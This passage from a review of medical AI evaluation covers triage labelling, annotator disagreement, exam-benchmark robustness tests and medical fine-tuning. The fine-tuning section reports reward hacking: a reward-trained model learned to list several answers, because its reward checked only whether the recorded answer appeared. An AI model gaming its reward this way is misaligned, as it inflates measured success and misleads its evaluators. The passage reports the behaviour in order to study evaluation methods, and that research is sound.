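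The labeller may also have information that the model lacks. A hospital doctor can look up test results or remember the patient, whereas the models received at most the message and a few fields from the record, such as diagnoses and medications. Adding those fields helped little, as accuracy on the team's messages rose from 70% to 73% for the fine-tuned MedGemma and fell from 62% to 59% for GPT-OSS-120B, a general model.

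Zhou and Li instead told their labellers to judge from the text alone. The model then has the same information as the labeller, but their choice may be wrong for the patient, because a phone call could have changed the label. Labellers could flag a message as lacking information, but they still had to choose one of the four actions.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first labelled all the messages. Two researchers then reviewed the 300 test messages and changed 114 of the labels (38%). Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.35 between the model's labels and the final ones, which is low. The 700 training messages kept the model's labels, which put 40% of them in the two most urgent categories, compared with 21% of the test messages after review. If the two sets of messages were otherwise similar, Sonnet assigned the two most urgent categories about twice as often as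 the researchers would have. This mismatch may explain part of BioBERT's poor result.

It isn't clear that the two annotators were right, though. Neither was described as a clinician, and they didn't keep their separate first labels, so nobody can calculate how often they agreed.

Patients can also label their own messages. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, had long let patients in Southern California choose a category when they wrote to their doctors. In March 2023, its medical group there launched a Smart Messaging Tool that sorts messages by topic and flags serious ones. In a study of more than 3 million messages, the tool was right 81% of the time and the old system 44%, according to The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top*. The 44% is the accuracy of the patients' own choices, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal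 add-on helps docs read messages faster*.

Patients know what they want from the clinic but may not know which symptoms are dangerous. Khang Nguyen, a physician executive at the group, gives the example of someone who reports a weak arm without realising that a stroke needs urgent treatment. The developers therefore set the tool to accept more false alarms when flagging serious messages, which lowered its scores on standard measures.

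The time before clinicians read serious messages fell from 22 hours to 5. The group also opened a central hub of clinicians to answer messages, so the tool may not account for the whole drop. Neither account gives the share of serious messages that the tool missed, or how often the annotators agreed on the correct answers.

In Kaiser's Northern California region, triage nurses and physicians labelled about 20,000 messages by topic and urgency to train a similar system, according to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research. In *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, Liu, Kaercher and colleagues (2024) used such tools to describe what patients write about. Xi (2025), in *Natural language processing (NLP) model sped up patient message management*, summarises another group's finding that automatic labelling shortened the wait for a first response,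 though this doesn't establish that the labels were right.

### When clinicians disagree

Suppose three clinicians each mark the same 100 messages as urgent or not. They all agree on 80 and split two to one on the other 20. Taking a majority vote makes those 20 labels look as certain as the other 80.

Now score the clinicians against the vote. Each matches it on the 80 agreed messages. On each split message two of the three match it, so the average clinician's score is

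80 + 20 × 2/3 ≈ 93 out of 100.

A model that scores 95 matches the clinicians' vote slightly more often than the average clinician does, but it may not be safer. A clinician differs from the vote only on messages where the three disagree. The model's five mismatches could be on messages that all three marked urgent, such as those from patients with crushing chest pain.

Even the 93 overstates how well the clinicians agree, because each of them helped decide the vote. The average clinician would match a single colleague on only about 87 messages (80 + 20 × 1/3).

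The vote also depends on who was on the panel. Imagine a message that two-thirds of all clinicians would call urgent. The chance that a random panel of three votes "urgent" is

(2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 20/27, or about 74%.

About one panel in four would record the opposite label for the same message.

Fine-tuning can turn a narrow vote into a confident prediction. If a model gives a probability p that a message is urgent, a common training penalty is

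−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)],

where q is the label. The penalty is smallest when p equals q. After a two-to-one vote for "urgent", q is 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. Developers who kept the individual votes could set q to 2/3 instead. The model would then aim for 67% on that message, and the clinic could decide for itself how much doubt justifies a call to the patient.

None of the message studies described here trained a model this way, but Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues come close to scoring a model on the spread of opinion among annotators in *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*. Five epilepsy specialists labelled 503 messages to one Boston-area clinic as urgent or non-urgent, after practising on 50 others until their agreement was high (a kappa of at least 0.80). All five still agreed on only 384 of the 503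 messages (76%).

The researchers scored six general models without fine-tuning, first on the 384 messages the specialists labeled unanimously and then on all 503, using the majority label. The published rates and margins of error imply that the specialists labeled 13 messages urgent unanimously and 60 urgent by majority, so at least one specialist disagreed on 47 of the 60.

| Model | Caught, unanimously urgent (of 13) | Caught, urgent by a split vote (of 47) | Sensitivity on all 60 |
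|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 46 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 40 | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13 | 36 | 82% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 13 | 34 | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 32 | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 9 | 25 | 57% |

Five of the six models have identical, perfect scores on the unanimous messages, so only the split votes separate them. GPT-5's lead came with about 95 false alarms among the 443 messages that most specialists considered non-urgent. Moura Junior and colleagues conclude that such systems can safely rule out urgent messages, but this conclusion is based on 13 clear cases. Catching all 13 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 75%.

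Moura Junior and colleagues used a third standard for comparison, which accepts any answer that at least one specialist gave. On a yes-or-no question, this means either answer counts as correct when the specialists disagree about a message. They also asked the specialists to rate their confidence in each label, which would have allowed a finer measure, but the main results don't use those ratings.

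There are still good reasons to give each message a single label. Staff have to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to call a patient now. Annotators may also disagree because one was tired or misunderstood a rule, and averaging their labels would preserve a mistake that a senior colleague could correct. Collecting several opinions per message is also expensive. Gatto and colleagues paid their annotators $50 an hour and could afford second opinions on only a small sample.

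Basu and colleagues give another reason not to require unanimity, which is that they wanted to keep ambiguous messages that still had a defensible answer. They settled disagreements among their three physicians by majority vote, and a senior physician decided any remaining splits. The epilepsy results support this choice, since nearly every model looked perfect on the unanimous messages. Agreement among Basu's physicians was fairly high before any votes, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.82 on whether a message contained a hazard and 0.76 on the type of hazard.

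These are good arguments for settling on one label, but they don't justify discarding the individual votes. Basu and colleagues mark the labels that the senior physician decided, so that others can repeat the analysis without those labels. With every vote on file, researchers could report a model's misses separately for messages the annotators agreed on and messages they disagreed on, which would identify the model that misses five clear cases of chest pain.

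### Labels from one place

Testing a model on messages from another source would help show whether it has learned to recognise urgency or just one team's labelling habits. Shifa and colleagues, Moura Junior and colleagues, and Zhou and Li each used messages from a single source. Gatto and colleagues used three, but they trained a separate version of each model for each source, so their results don't show whether a model trained on Reddit posts would work in a hospital.

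Basu and colleagues' Medicaid study comes closest to such a test. GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the hazards in the physicians' scripted cases but 32% of those in the real messages. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 81% to 30%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 30% to 2%. There were only 27 scripted hazards, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

One likely reason is that a physician who scripts a hazard knows the answer first and writes a message to fit it. Real patients often leave out the key detail, and someone else has to decide afterward what their messages mean.

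For each message, the researchers also gave the models the eight most similar messages from a set of 1,280 that physicians had labelled for the same patient network. With these examples, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught every hazard in the scripted cases, but their sensitivity on the real messages fell further, to 26% and 22%.

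## What does a high score on medical exam questions measure?

A benchmark records which option a model picked, but not how the model chose it. In the MedQA question about the 27-year-old man who has pain on urinating after a trip to Cancun, a model could work through the case and infer chlamydia from the urine results. It could also use clues in the options, such as ruling out lupus because it is the only one that isn't an infection. Or its training data could have included the question and its answer.

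A model can earn the same point on an exam question by working out the answer, by using clues in the list of options, or by recalling the published question from its training data. A patient who types in the same symptoms gives no list of options, and the case isn't a published question, so the model has to work out the answer. Researchers have tried to separate the three routes by changing the exam questions and checking whether the scores drop.

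### Taking the options away

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on the 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, with and without the answer options. They left out PubMedQA because its answers are always yes, no or maybe. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each written answer matched the recorded one. Without the options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% overall, from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA, and from 76.3% to 40.7% on MedMCQA. The table shows six of the twelve models, all run in September 2026. The MedGemma models are medically specialised and the others are general.

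| Model | With options | Without options | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |

Some loss is inevitable, because a model can't get lucky without a list to guess from. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, it scores

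k + (1 − k)/4.

With k at 50.9%, this gives 63.2%, but the models averaged 82.3%. Assuming they kept every point they could earn unaided, they picked the right option on about 64% of the questions they couldn't otherwise answer, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

The options helped the models a great deal, but choosing the right one can still take knowledge. A doctor who can't recall a drug's name may recognise it in a list. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test doctors without the options, so nobody knows how many points doctors would lose. The expert score of 87% on MedQA comes from a test with options, so it is not a fair comparison for the models' 59.3% without them.

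The drop in score without answer options also depends heavily on the questions. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models averaged 57.0% without options across five datasets. One of them, Qwen3-4B, lost 16.6 points on MedQA but 54.0 on a set of dermatology questions. Two medically specialised models, Med42-8B and Med42-70B, lost 42.0 and 40.0 points on the dermatology set.

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude from the MedGemma results that models with medical training rely more on the answer options. Another possible explanation is that MedGemma 27B did almost no step-by-step reasoning when it wasn't given the options. Their records show that it used about 180 tokens per question (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) without the options and about 1,600 with them. The 180 tokens include the question itself, which averages 82 words.

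Part of the difference comes from longer prompts, since the first figure also covers the PubMedQA abstracts. But the three models that lost the most points also had the largest drops in token use. Tokens per question fell by a factor of about 9 to 11 for MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and the general model Qwen 3.5 9B, and by less than 4.5 for every other model. These three may have done badly partly because they answered without reasoning first.

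### Why another study found a much smaller loss

In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) also tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 with and without answer options, using MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. Without the options, the five large models, all general, lost only 2 to 5 points, while the six small models, three general and three medically specialised, gained 5 to 12 points.

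Three models appear in both studies, so it is possible to compare them directly. Each cell gives accuracy with the options, then without.

| Model and benchmark | Nananukul and Kejriwal | Cocchieri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedQA | 90.6% → 68.2% | 91.8% → 89.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedMCQA | 75.5% → 42.4% | 76.6% → 69.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedQA | 85.3% → 62.0% | 85.8% → 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedMCQA | 68.8% → 34.5% | 70.8% → 65.2% |
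| MedGemma 4B, MedQA | 85.5% → 43.1% | 65.7% → 73.0% |
| MedGemma 4B, MedMCQA | 73.0% → 32.6% | 57.8% → 56.2% |

Each of the two GPT-OSS models scores almost the same in both studies when the options are visible, so the disagreement comes from how each team ran and scored the test without options.

One difference is the wording of the questions. Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each question to stand alone, keeping the patient's case word for word and changing only the final sentence, so that "Which of the following is" became "What is". It dropped any question that couldn't work without its options, such as one that asks for an exception. Nananukul and Kejriwal only removed the options. One of their MedMCQA questions begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which has many correct answers when no options are given.

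Other teams have also had trouble removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-ended version of MedQA that leaves out questions about exceptions, questions with missing images, and questions whose answer depends on the list of options. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), researchers could convert 68% of more than 38,000 exam questions to formats that depend less on the options, including open-ended questions.

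Unsuitable questions could explain much of the gap on MedMCQA but very little of it on MedQA. GPT-4.1 dropped 14 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, which could move a score by about one point. It dropped more than a quarter of MedMCQA's questions. If the same share of Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedMCQA questions were unsuitable, and GPT-OSS 120B got all of those wrong, its accuracy on the rest would be about 59%, up from 42.4% but still 11 points below the 69.8% in the other study.

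Differences in scoring probably account for much of the remainder. In ReMedQA, a judge model matched the written answer to the closest of the four options. When GPT-5-mini recommended olopatadine eye drops for an allergy, the judge matched this to ketotifen, a different drug of the same kind. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge saw the recorded answer but not the other options, and had to decide whether the model's answer was the same, so it could easily reject an answer like this.

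Another judge in ReMedQA applied a looser standard than an answer key, because it could give credit for a sensible answer that matched none of the options. For example, one question depended on a picture of a young woman's nails that the dataset doesn't include. GPT-5-mini guessed iron deficiency, and the judge accepted the guess as medically sound. A medical expert reviewed 200 of this judge's rulings and considered 81% of them fully correct.

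Cocchieri and colleagues also had their models reason before answering in both formats, which avoids the problem with the token counts.

MedGemma 4B's scores on MedQA with the options visible differ between the two studies, at 85.5% in one and 65.7% in the other. Cocchieri and colleagues ran the published weights on their own machine, while Nananukul and Kejriwal used another company's service, which may have had different settings or a different version of the model. Until someone explains the difference, the 40-point loss is weak evidence about medically specialised models.

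Strong general models could therefore lose a few points or more than 20, depending largely on how exact the written answer has to be. A looser standard is reasonable when the choice is between two similar allergy drugs, but it would be a poor way to score a question about which nerve a surgeon might cut.

### Answering without seeing the question

If the options contain clues, a model should be able to beat random guessing without seeing the question. Cocchieri and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B only the four options. The models scored between 37% and 44% on MedQA and MedMCQA, and around 50% on the medical parts of MMLU. Random guessing would score 25%. The prompt told the models that they had trained on the dataset and should recall the answer or else guess.

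GPT-5-mini's written reasoning shows how it got some of these points. One set of options was a brace that turns the foot outward, an operation to fuse joints in the forefoot, reassurance, and surgery on the capsules of the foot joints. The model inferred that the hidden question was about a baby whose foot turns inward. It reasoned that the brace treats clubfoot, whereas a milder condition that looks similar usually resolves on its own, and it correctly chose reassurance. This takes medical knowledge, but the model had no information about the patient.

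GPT-5-mini also got points by luck. One hidden question asked how quickly alginate sets into a gel at 20 degrees, and the options were four ranges of minutes. The model recalled a question about how long the muscle relaxant suxamethonium lasts and picked three to four minutes, which happened to be the recorded answer.

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tried to remove all medical knowledge from the test. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex and wrote notes on its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions based on it, 488 in total. The team also produced a French version. No model had seen the textbooks, and none could have learned about the organ elsewhere because it doesn't exist.

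The models, which included GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), Llama 3 and two small medically specialised models, averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who had recently passed at least one step of the US licensing exam each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, about what guessing would give, and said they mostly had to guess.

In a follow-up, the researchers tested DeepSeek-V3 (the March 2025 version), which scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the answer options. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference (70.3%). In some of its explanations, it invented facts about the organ or assumed that the organ's diseases behave like real autoimmune diseases. In others, it used exam technique, such as preferring the most specific option when the others were vague.

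This is good evidence that models can score well on questions about things they don't know, but it probably overstates how much that helps them on a real exam. Language models wrote both the right and wrong options, and other language models may notice patterns in such writing that physicians don't. The researchers shuffled the options and found that an option's length didn't explain DeepSeek's choices, but they couldn't rule out subtler patterns. The 37% to 44% that models scored on real exam options is a better guide.

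Many of the questions that a model can answer from the options alone are ones it could also answer properly, so subtracting that 40% or so from its usual score doesn't isolate its medical ability.

### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. The researchers argued that a model that reasons through the case should do as well on the altered questions as on the originals, since the medicine is the same.

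Six general models tested in March and April 2025 all did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each gave between 18 and 25 fewer correct answers, although the paper's text and table disagree about which model dropped by how many.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two models in the group built to reason at length before answering, held up best. This suggests working through the case contributes to their scores.

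However, the altered question is harder even for someone who reasons well. They could answer the original by recognising one good treatment, but now they have to rule out all three other options. A cautious doctor might also choose a mediocre treatment over none. Bedi and colleagues didn't test people, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to language models.

The result seems solid. Cocchieri and colleagues made the same change to all 1,259 of their MedQA questions, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 83.1% to 41.7%, close to its fall from 80.9% to 42.6% on the 68 questions. Newer models did better but still lost a lot, with GPT-5-mini falling from 94.4% to 72.4%.

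*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gave an easier version of the test to newer flagship models, including ones from the Claude Opus, Grok and Gemini families. The researchers removed the right option from 100 MedQA questions and explicitly invited the models to decline. The best models still picked a wrong option about one time in ten, and the worst about one time in five. Merely shuffling the options had no detectable effect on three of the four models, so those three no longer rely much on the position of the right answer.

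### Seven versions of one question

Cocchieri and colleagues combined several of these changes into a measure of reliability. Every model answered each question in seven versions:

1. the original, with four lettered options
2. the right option always in position D, where it appears least often in the original tests
3. no letters on the options
4. Roman numerals in place of letters
5. an instruction to pick the three wrong options
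6. "None of the provided options" in place of the right one
7. the rewritten question with no options

They then calculated two scores. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, even if that answer is wrong.

The table gives averages over MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. The small models are in pairs, with each medically specialised model below the general model it was developed from. The last column leaves out the "None of the provided options" version.

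| Model | Accuracy, original version | ReCon | ReAcc | ReAcc without "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 62.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.1% | 61.2% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 50.7% | 45.6% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.6% | 17.3% | 8.9% | 19.3% |
| Med42-8B (medical) | 65.4% | 19.2% | 12.9% | 29.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.2% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| MediPhi (medical) | 62.6% | 15.8% | 11.6% | 27.7% |
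| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 9.2% | 6.3% | 20.8% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 64.6% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 24.9% |

ReAcc is strict because a model must get all seven versions of a question right. If a model got each version right 90% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, its ReAcc would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. ReAcc also can't be higher than accuracy on the hardest version, which for GPT-5-mini is the "none" version, at 64.1%. Its ReAcc of 58.0% is close to that limit, so its low score mostly reflects one difficult version rather than erratic answers across all seven.

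Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical specialisation does not improve reliability. Across all seven versions, Med42-8B has a higher ReAcc than the general model it came from, but MediPhi and MedGemma 4B have a lower ReAcc than theirs. This conclusion also depends heavily on the "none" version. Without it, all three medical models have a higher ReAcc than their general models, though MediPhi leads by only two points.

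On the "none" version of MedQA, MedGemma 4B got 4.7% right and Gemma 3 4B got 11.1%, both far below the 25% expected from guessing. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may lead a model to assume that one of the listed answers is correct, as it nearly always is in exam questions. The comparison covers only small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about larger medical models.

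### Remembering the question

Copies of MedQA are widely available on the web. Developers of closed models don't publish their training data, so Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for indirect signs that models had seen the questions before. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the model's question tested the same thing as the original.

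Memorized questions seem to explain little of the models' high scores. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 9.3%, and the best models on the exam were also the best at rebuilding it. But the models still averaged 81.0% on the questions they couldn't rebuild, compared with 88.4% on those they could and 82.3% overall.

Without the options, the gap was larger, 48.4% versus 62.9%. Even this gap may not be due to memory, because some questions are easier both to answer and to rebuild. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared how different models did on the same question, the link between rebuilding a question and answering it correctly disappeared.

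Models can also reconstruct a question they haven't seen, as GPT-5-mini nearly did with the baby's foot. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 of the successful attempts and agreed that 107 could have come from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither run found an attempt that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. However, the instructions called for a minimal question with no invented patient details, so a model that had memorized such details might have left them out.

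The researchers therefore ran a more direct test, giving the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asking them to write the rest. Half of the prompts named the dataset and asked for its exact wording, while the others described the text only as a medical exam question. If the models had stored the text, naming the source should have helped them reproduce it. The completions overlapped with the true endings almost equally either way (22.4 against 22.3 on a 100-point scale). Only 10 of 2,160 completions were nearly word for word when the prompt named the dataset, and 4 of 2,160 when it didn't.

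These tests make large-scale recitation unlikely, but a model could still have learned which answer is recorded for a type of case without being able to recite the text. The cleanest check would be to use questions written after a model's training ended. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend keeping some questions private, releasing new ones on a schedule, and reporting scores separately for questions newer than the model. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, a benchmark whose questions can be regenerated. New questions need new answer keys, however, and even keys that have been used for years contain errors.

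### A cheap screen for knowledge

Neither of the two main critiques calls for abandoning these exams. Cocchieri and colleagues call multiple-choice tests a "practical and scalable screening tool" and consider them necessary but not sufficient for assessing medical knowledge. Nananukul and Kejriwal would keep the benchmarks but withhold the answer options, accept more than one defensible answer, and give the model's reasoning as much weight as its final answer.

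One reason to keep multiple-choice exam questions is their low cost. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent $60.60 running twelve models on all 3,076 questions, and a simple program can check the answer letters. Judging the written answers and rebuilt questions cost about another $105, which is still cheap compared with clinicians' time.

Exam scores also put models in roughly the right order. The twelve models' rankings with and without answer options have a rank correlation of about 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The top four stay in the same order, and Llama 3.1 8B stays last, with its score falling from 62.8% to 30.1%. A model that often can't pick the right nerve from a list of four is unlikely to name it without the list. The small models in ReMedQA, which did better without options, are a possible exception, but they benefited from the looser scoring.

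Exam scores are less useful for choosing among good models. The four best models score within about 1 point of one another when the questions include answer options, but their scores spread over 7 points without them. Removing the options can also change the order of models in the middle of the table, where a hospital might look for one to run on its own computers. MedGemma 27B scores higher than Mistral Large 3 with the options (86.1% versus 84.9%), but Mistral Large 3 leads by almost 9 points without them.

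## Does fine-tuning on medical data make a model more reliable?

Fine-tuning on medical data raises scores, sometimes enormously, but mostly on tasks that resemble the training examples. In one study, the two MedGemma models lost more points than any general model when the researchers removed the answer options, although another team measured a much smaller loss. Fine-tuning can also teach a model things its developers never intended.

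### What the training rewards

The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights to lower a penalty, which depends on how probable the model makes the reference answer to each prompt:

penalty = −ln p(reference answer | prompt)

For an answer of several tokens, p is the product of each token's probability given everything before it.

One MedQA question describes a man who has pain on urinating after a trip to Cancun. If a model gives the letter for chlamydia a probability of 0.40, its penalty is 0.92. If training raises the probability to 0.90, the penalty drops to 0.11. The drop is the same whether the model has linked the urine results with chlamydia, become more inclined to reply with a single letter, or learned to recognise a habit of exam writers. Any of these changes would raise its score on similar exam questions, but only the link with chlamydia would help a man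 who tells a chatbot that it burns when he pees, and only if the model still makes the link from his wording.

With reinforcement learning, as in the MedCalc-Bench experiment, the model can reach the answer by its own method, but the reward still depends on one recorded answer, usually in one format.

### One model, three answer formats

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the gain from fine-tuning on one answer format carries over to another. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model from 2024, on questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. They trained some copies to pick an option, some to write a short answer, and some to write a ranked list of possible answers. The supervised copies learned from a larger model's worked solutions, filtered to those that reached the recorded answer. The other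 copies learned by reward.

The team then tested the copies in all three formats on four exam benchmarks. A language model judged the written answers, and a list counted as correct if it contained the right answer. The last row shows results for AlphaMed, a medical model that another group trained from the same starting model using reinforcement learning.

| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer | Ranked list |
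|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Supervised, on multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Supervised, on short answers | 37.7% | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| Supervised, on lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| Reward, on multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Reward, on short answers | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| Reward, on lists | 20.5% | 30.4% | 60.9% |
| AlphaMed (reward, on multiple choice) | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |

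Supervised training on multiple-choice questions roughly tripled the model's multiple-choice score but raised its short-answer score by only five points. The starting model scored just 13.4% on multiple choice, probably because it handled the format badly, since it answered 43.2% of the questions correctly in its own words. Prompting it to reason first raised its multiple-choice score to 31.2% without any training.

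The copy trained on lists kept writing lists even when the prompt asked for something else, and the grader could not extract an answer from them. Its 1.2% score on short answers is therefore mostly due to format, and doesn't mean that the model had lost medical knowledge.

The copy that earned rewards for short answers learned to put several answers in its final answer, because the reward checked only whether the recorded answer appeared somewhere in it. This raised its reward during training, but the judge marked such answers down, and the model's score on the format it was trained on fell from 43.2% to 25.2%.

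AlphaMed's results show why it is risky to choose a model by its multiple-choice score alone. It did slightly better on multiple choice than the researchers' own reward-trained copy, which had the same starting model and training questions, but it scored 9.5% on short answers, against 46.3% for the copy. AlphaMed had trained for about twice as long, and its reward did not include points for correct layout, but neither difference mattered much when the researchers varied it in smaller experiments. A further round of reward training on short answers raised AlphaMed's score to 38.4%, so it had probably kept much of its knowledge. These results all come from small models, and larger ones may be less brittle.

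### Recognising an infection, sorting an inbox

The kind of task also matters. Savage, Ma and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2025), fine-tuned two small general models, Llama 3 8B and a version of Mistral 7B, on several clinical tasks. They scored most of them with F1, which has this formula:

F1 = 2 × (sensitivity × positive predictive value) / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

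F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. If a clinic's classifier caught 90% of urgent messages, but only 15% of the messages it flagged were urgent, its F1 would be 0.26.

The researchers also tried direct preference optimization after supervised fine-tuning. Each training example in this method has a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The table gives the results for Llama 3.

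| Task | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary infection (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Exam questions without options (accuracy) | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Message for a physician or a medical assistant (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Message urgent or not (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The infection task only requires checking whether a passage mentions both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. The wording was probably fairly regular too, because GPT-4 wrote the passages and physicians edited them. Three hundred training examples were enough for a near-perfect score.

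The urgency task has no such rule. Supervised fine-tuning probably did not help with it, since the drop from 0.81 to 0.79 is well within chance (P = .53). Preference tuning did help Llama 3, but Mistral fell from 0.88 to 0.87 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.85 after preference tuning. Savage and colleagues suggest that supervised training strengthens simple word associations, whereas preference tuning teaches subtler patterns by contrasting good and bad answers. They did not test this explanation, and it fits the urgency task poorly, because with only two labels the rejected answer is always the other label and adds no information about the message.

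One physician labelled all the Stanford messages for the two sorting tasks. The team graded 2,400 messages and kept 1,800, dropping those that were ambiguous or needed no reply. The 0.91 therefore measures agreement with one doctor on fairly clear messages. The epilepsy study described earlier found that ambiguous messages distinguished good models from bad ones.

### Does cardiology training teach cardiology?

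If fine-tuning put medical knowledge into a model, training on cardiology questions should improve its cardiology score more than training on another specialty would. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* with S-MedQA, a set of about 24,000 MedQA and MedMCQA questions sorted into 15 specialties. GPT-3.5 did most of the sorting, and a medical expert labelled the test questions and checked a sample of the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of six specialties and tested each version on all six.

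The model averaged 65.5% before fine-tuning. The published scores for the fine-tuned versions average 71.3% on their own specialty and 71.6% on the others. In five of the six specialties, all except neurology, the best score came from a version fine-tuned on a different specialty.

The ranking of the six versions isn't meaningful. On the 80 cardiology questions, the neurology version scored 69.9% and the cardiology version 69.3%, a difference of about half a question. The finding that training on the matching specialty gave no advantage is better supported. It held when the team cut every training set to 913 questions, the size of the smallest, and seven other models also showed no consistent advantage.

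The questions differed by specialty. On average, a specialty's training questions contained 63% of the specialised terms in its own test questions, but only 33% of those in another specialty's. Yet after fine-tuning on any one specialty, the model assigned higher probabilities to clinical terms from all six. After fine-tuning on social science questions instead, it assigned them much lower probabilities. Yan and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning mostly shifts the model from general text towards medicine and adds little specialised knowledge.

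A simpler possibility is that the model got better at exam questions in general. The social science comparison doesn't rule this out, because it measured the probabilities of medical terms, not accuracy on the medical tests. Training on all six specialties together gave the best average, 75.1%, so more data did help.

### Medical images

Two studies have compared medical models that read images with the general models they were built from. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma 4B against Gemma 3 4B, and LLaVA-Med against LLaVA. Each task had 100 images, half of them showing the disease, and the researchers asked about each image in six wordings.

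Brain tumours were the easiest task, since a tumour often shows up on a scan as a distinct bright mass. MedGemma reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for Gemma, but LLaVA-Med reached only 0.25, compared with 0.66 for LLaVA. Most models were close to guessing on skin cancer and on tissue samples from breast cancer, even though both medical models had trained on tissue images and MedGemma had also trained on skin images.

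The wording of the question sometimes mattered more than the medical training. MedGemma was right on 56% of the chest X-rays when it chose between "A) Pneumonia" and "B) No pneumonia", and on 75% when the researchers swapped the two options. LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50% with all six wordings, as a model would if it gave the same answer for every image.

The researchers also tested whether the models could see more than their short answers showed. They had each model describe the image at length and gave only the description to GPT-5.1 for a diagnosis. This improved results on moderately difficult tasks, but results on the hardest ones remained poor.

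In *Med-CMR*, Gong, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared medical models with their general counterparts on 20,653 questions about images from medical journals. On multiple choice, every medical model did worse than its counterpart. MedGemma 27B scored 28.9% against 37.1% for Gemma 3 27B, and Lingshu-32B scored 30.5% against 33.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When the models wrote their own answers, three of the four medical models did better, and only MedGemma 27B did worse.

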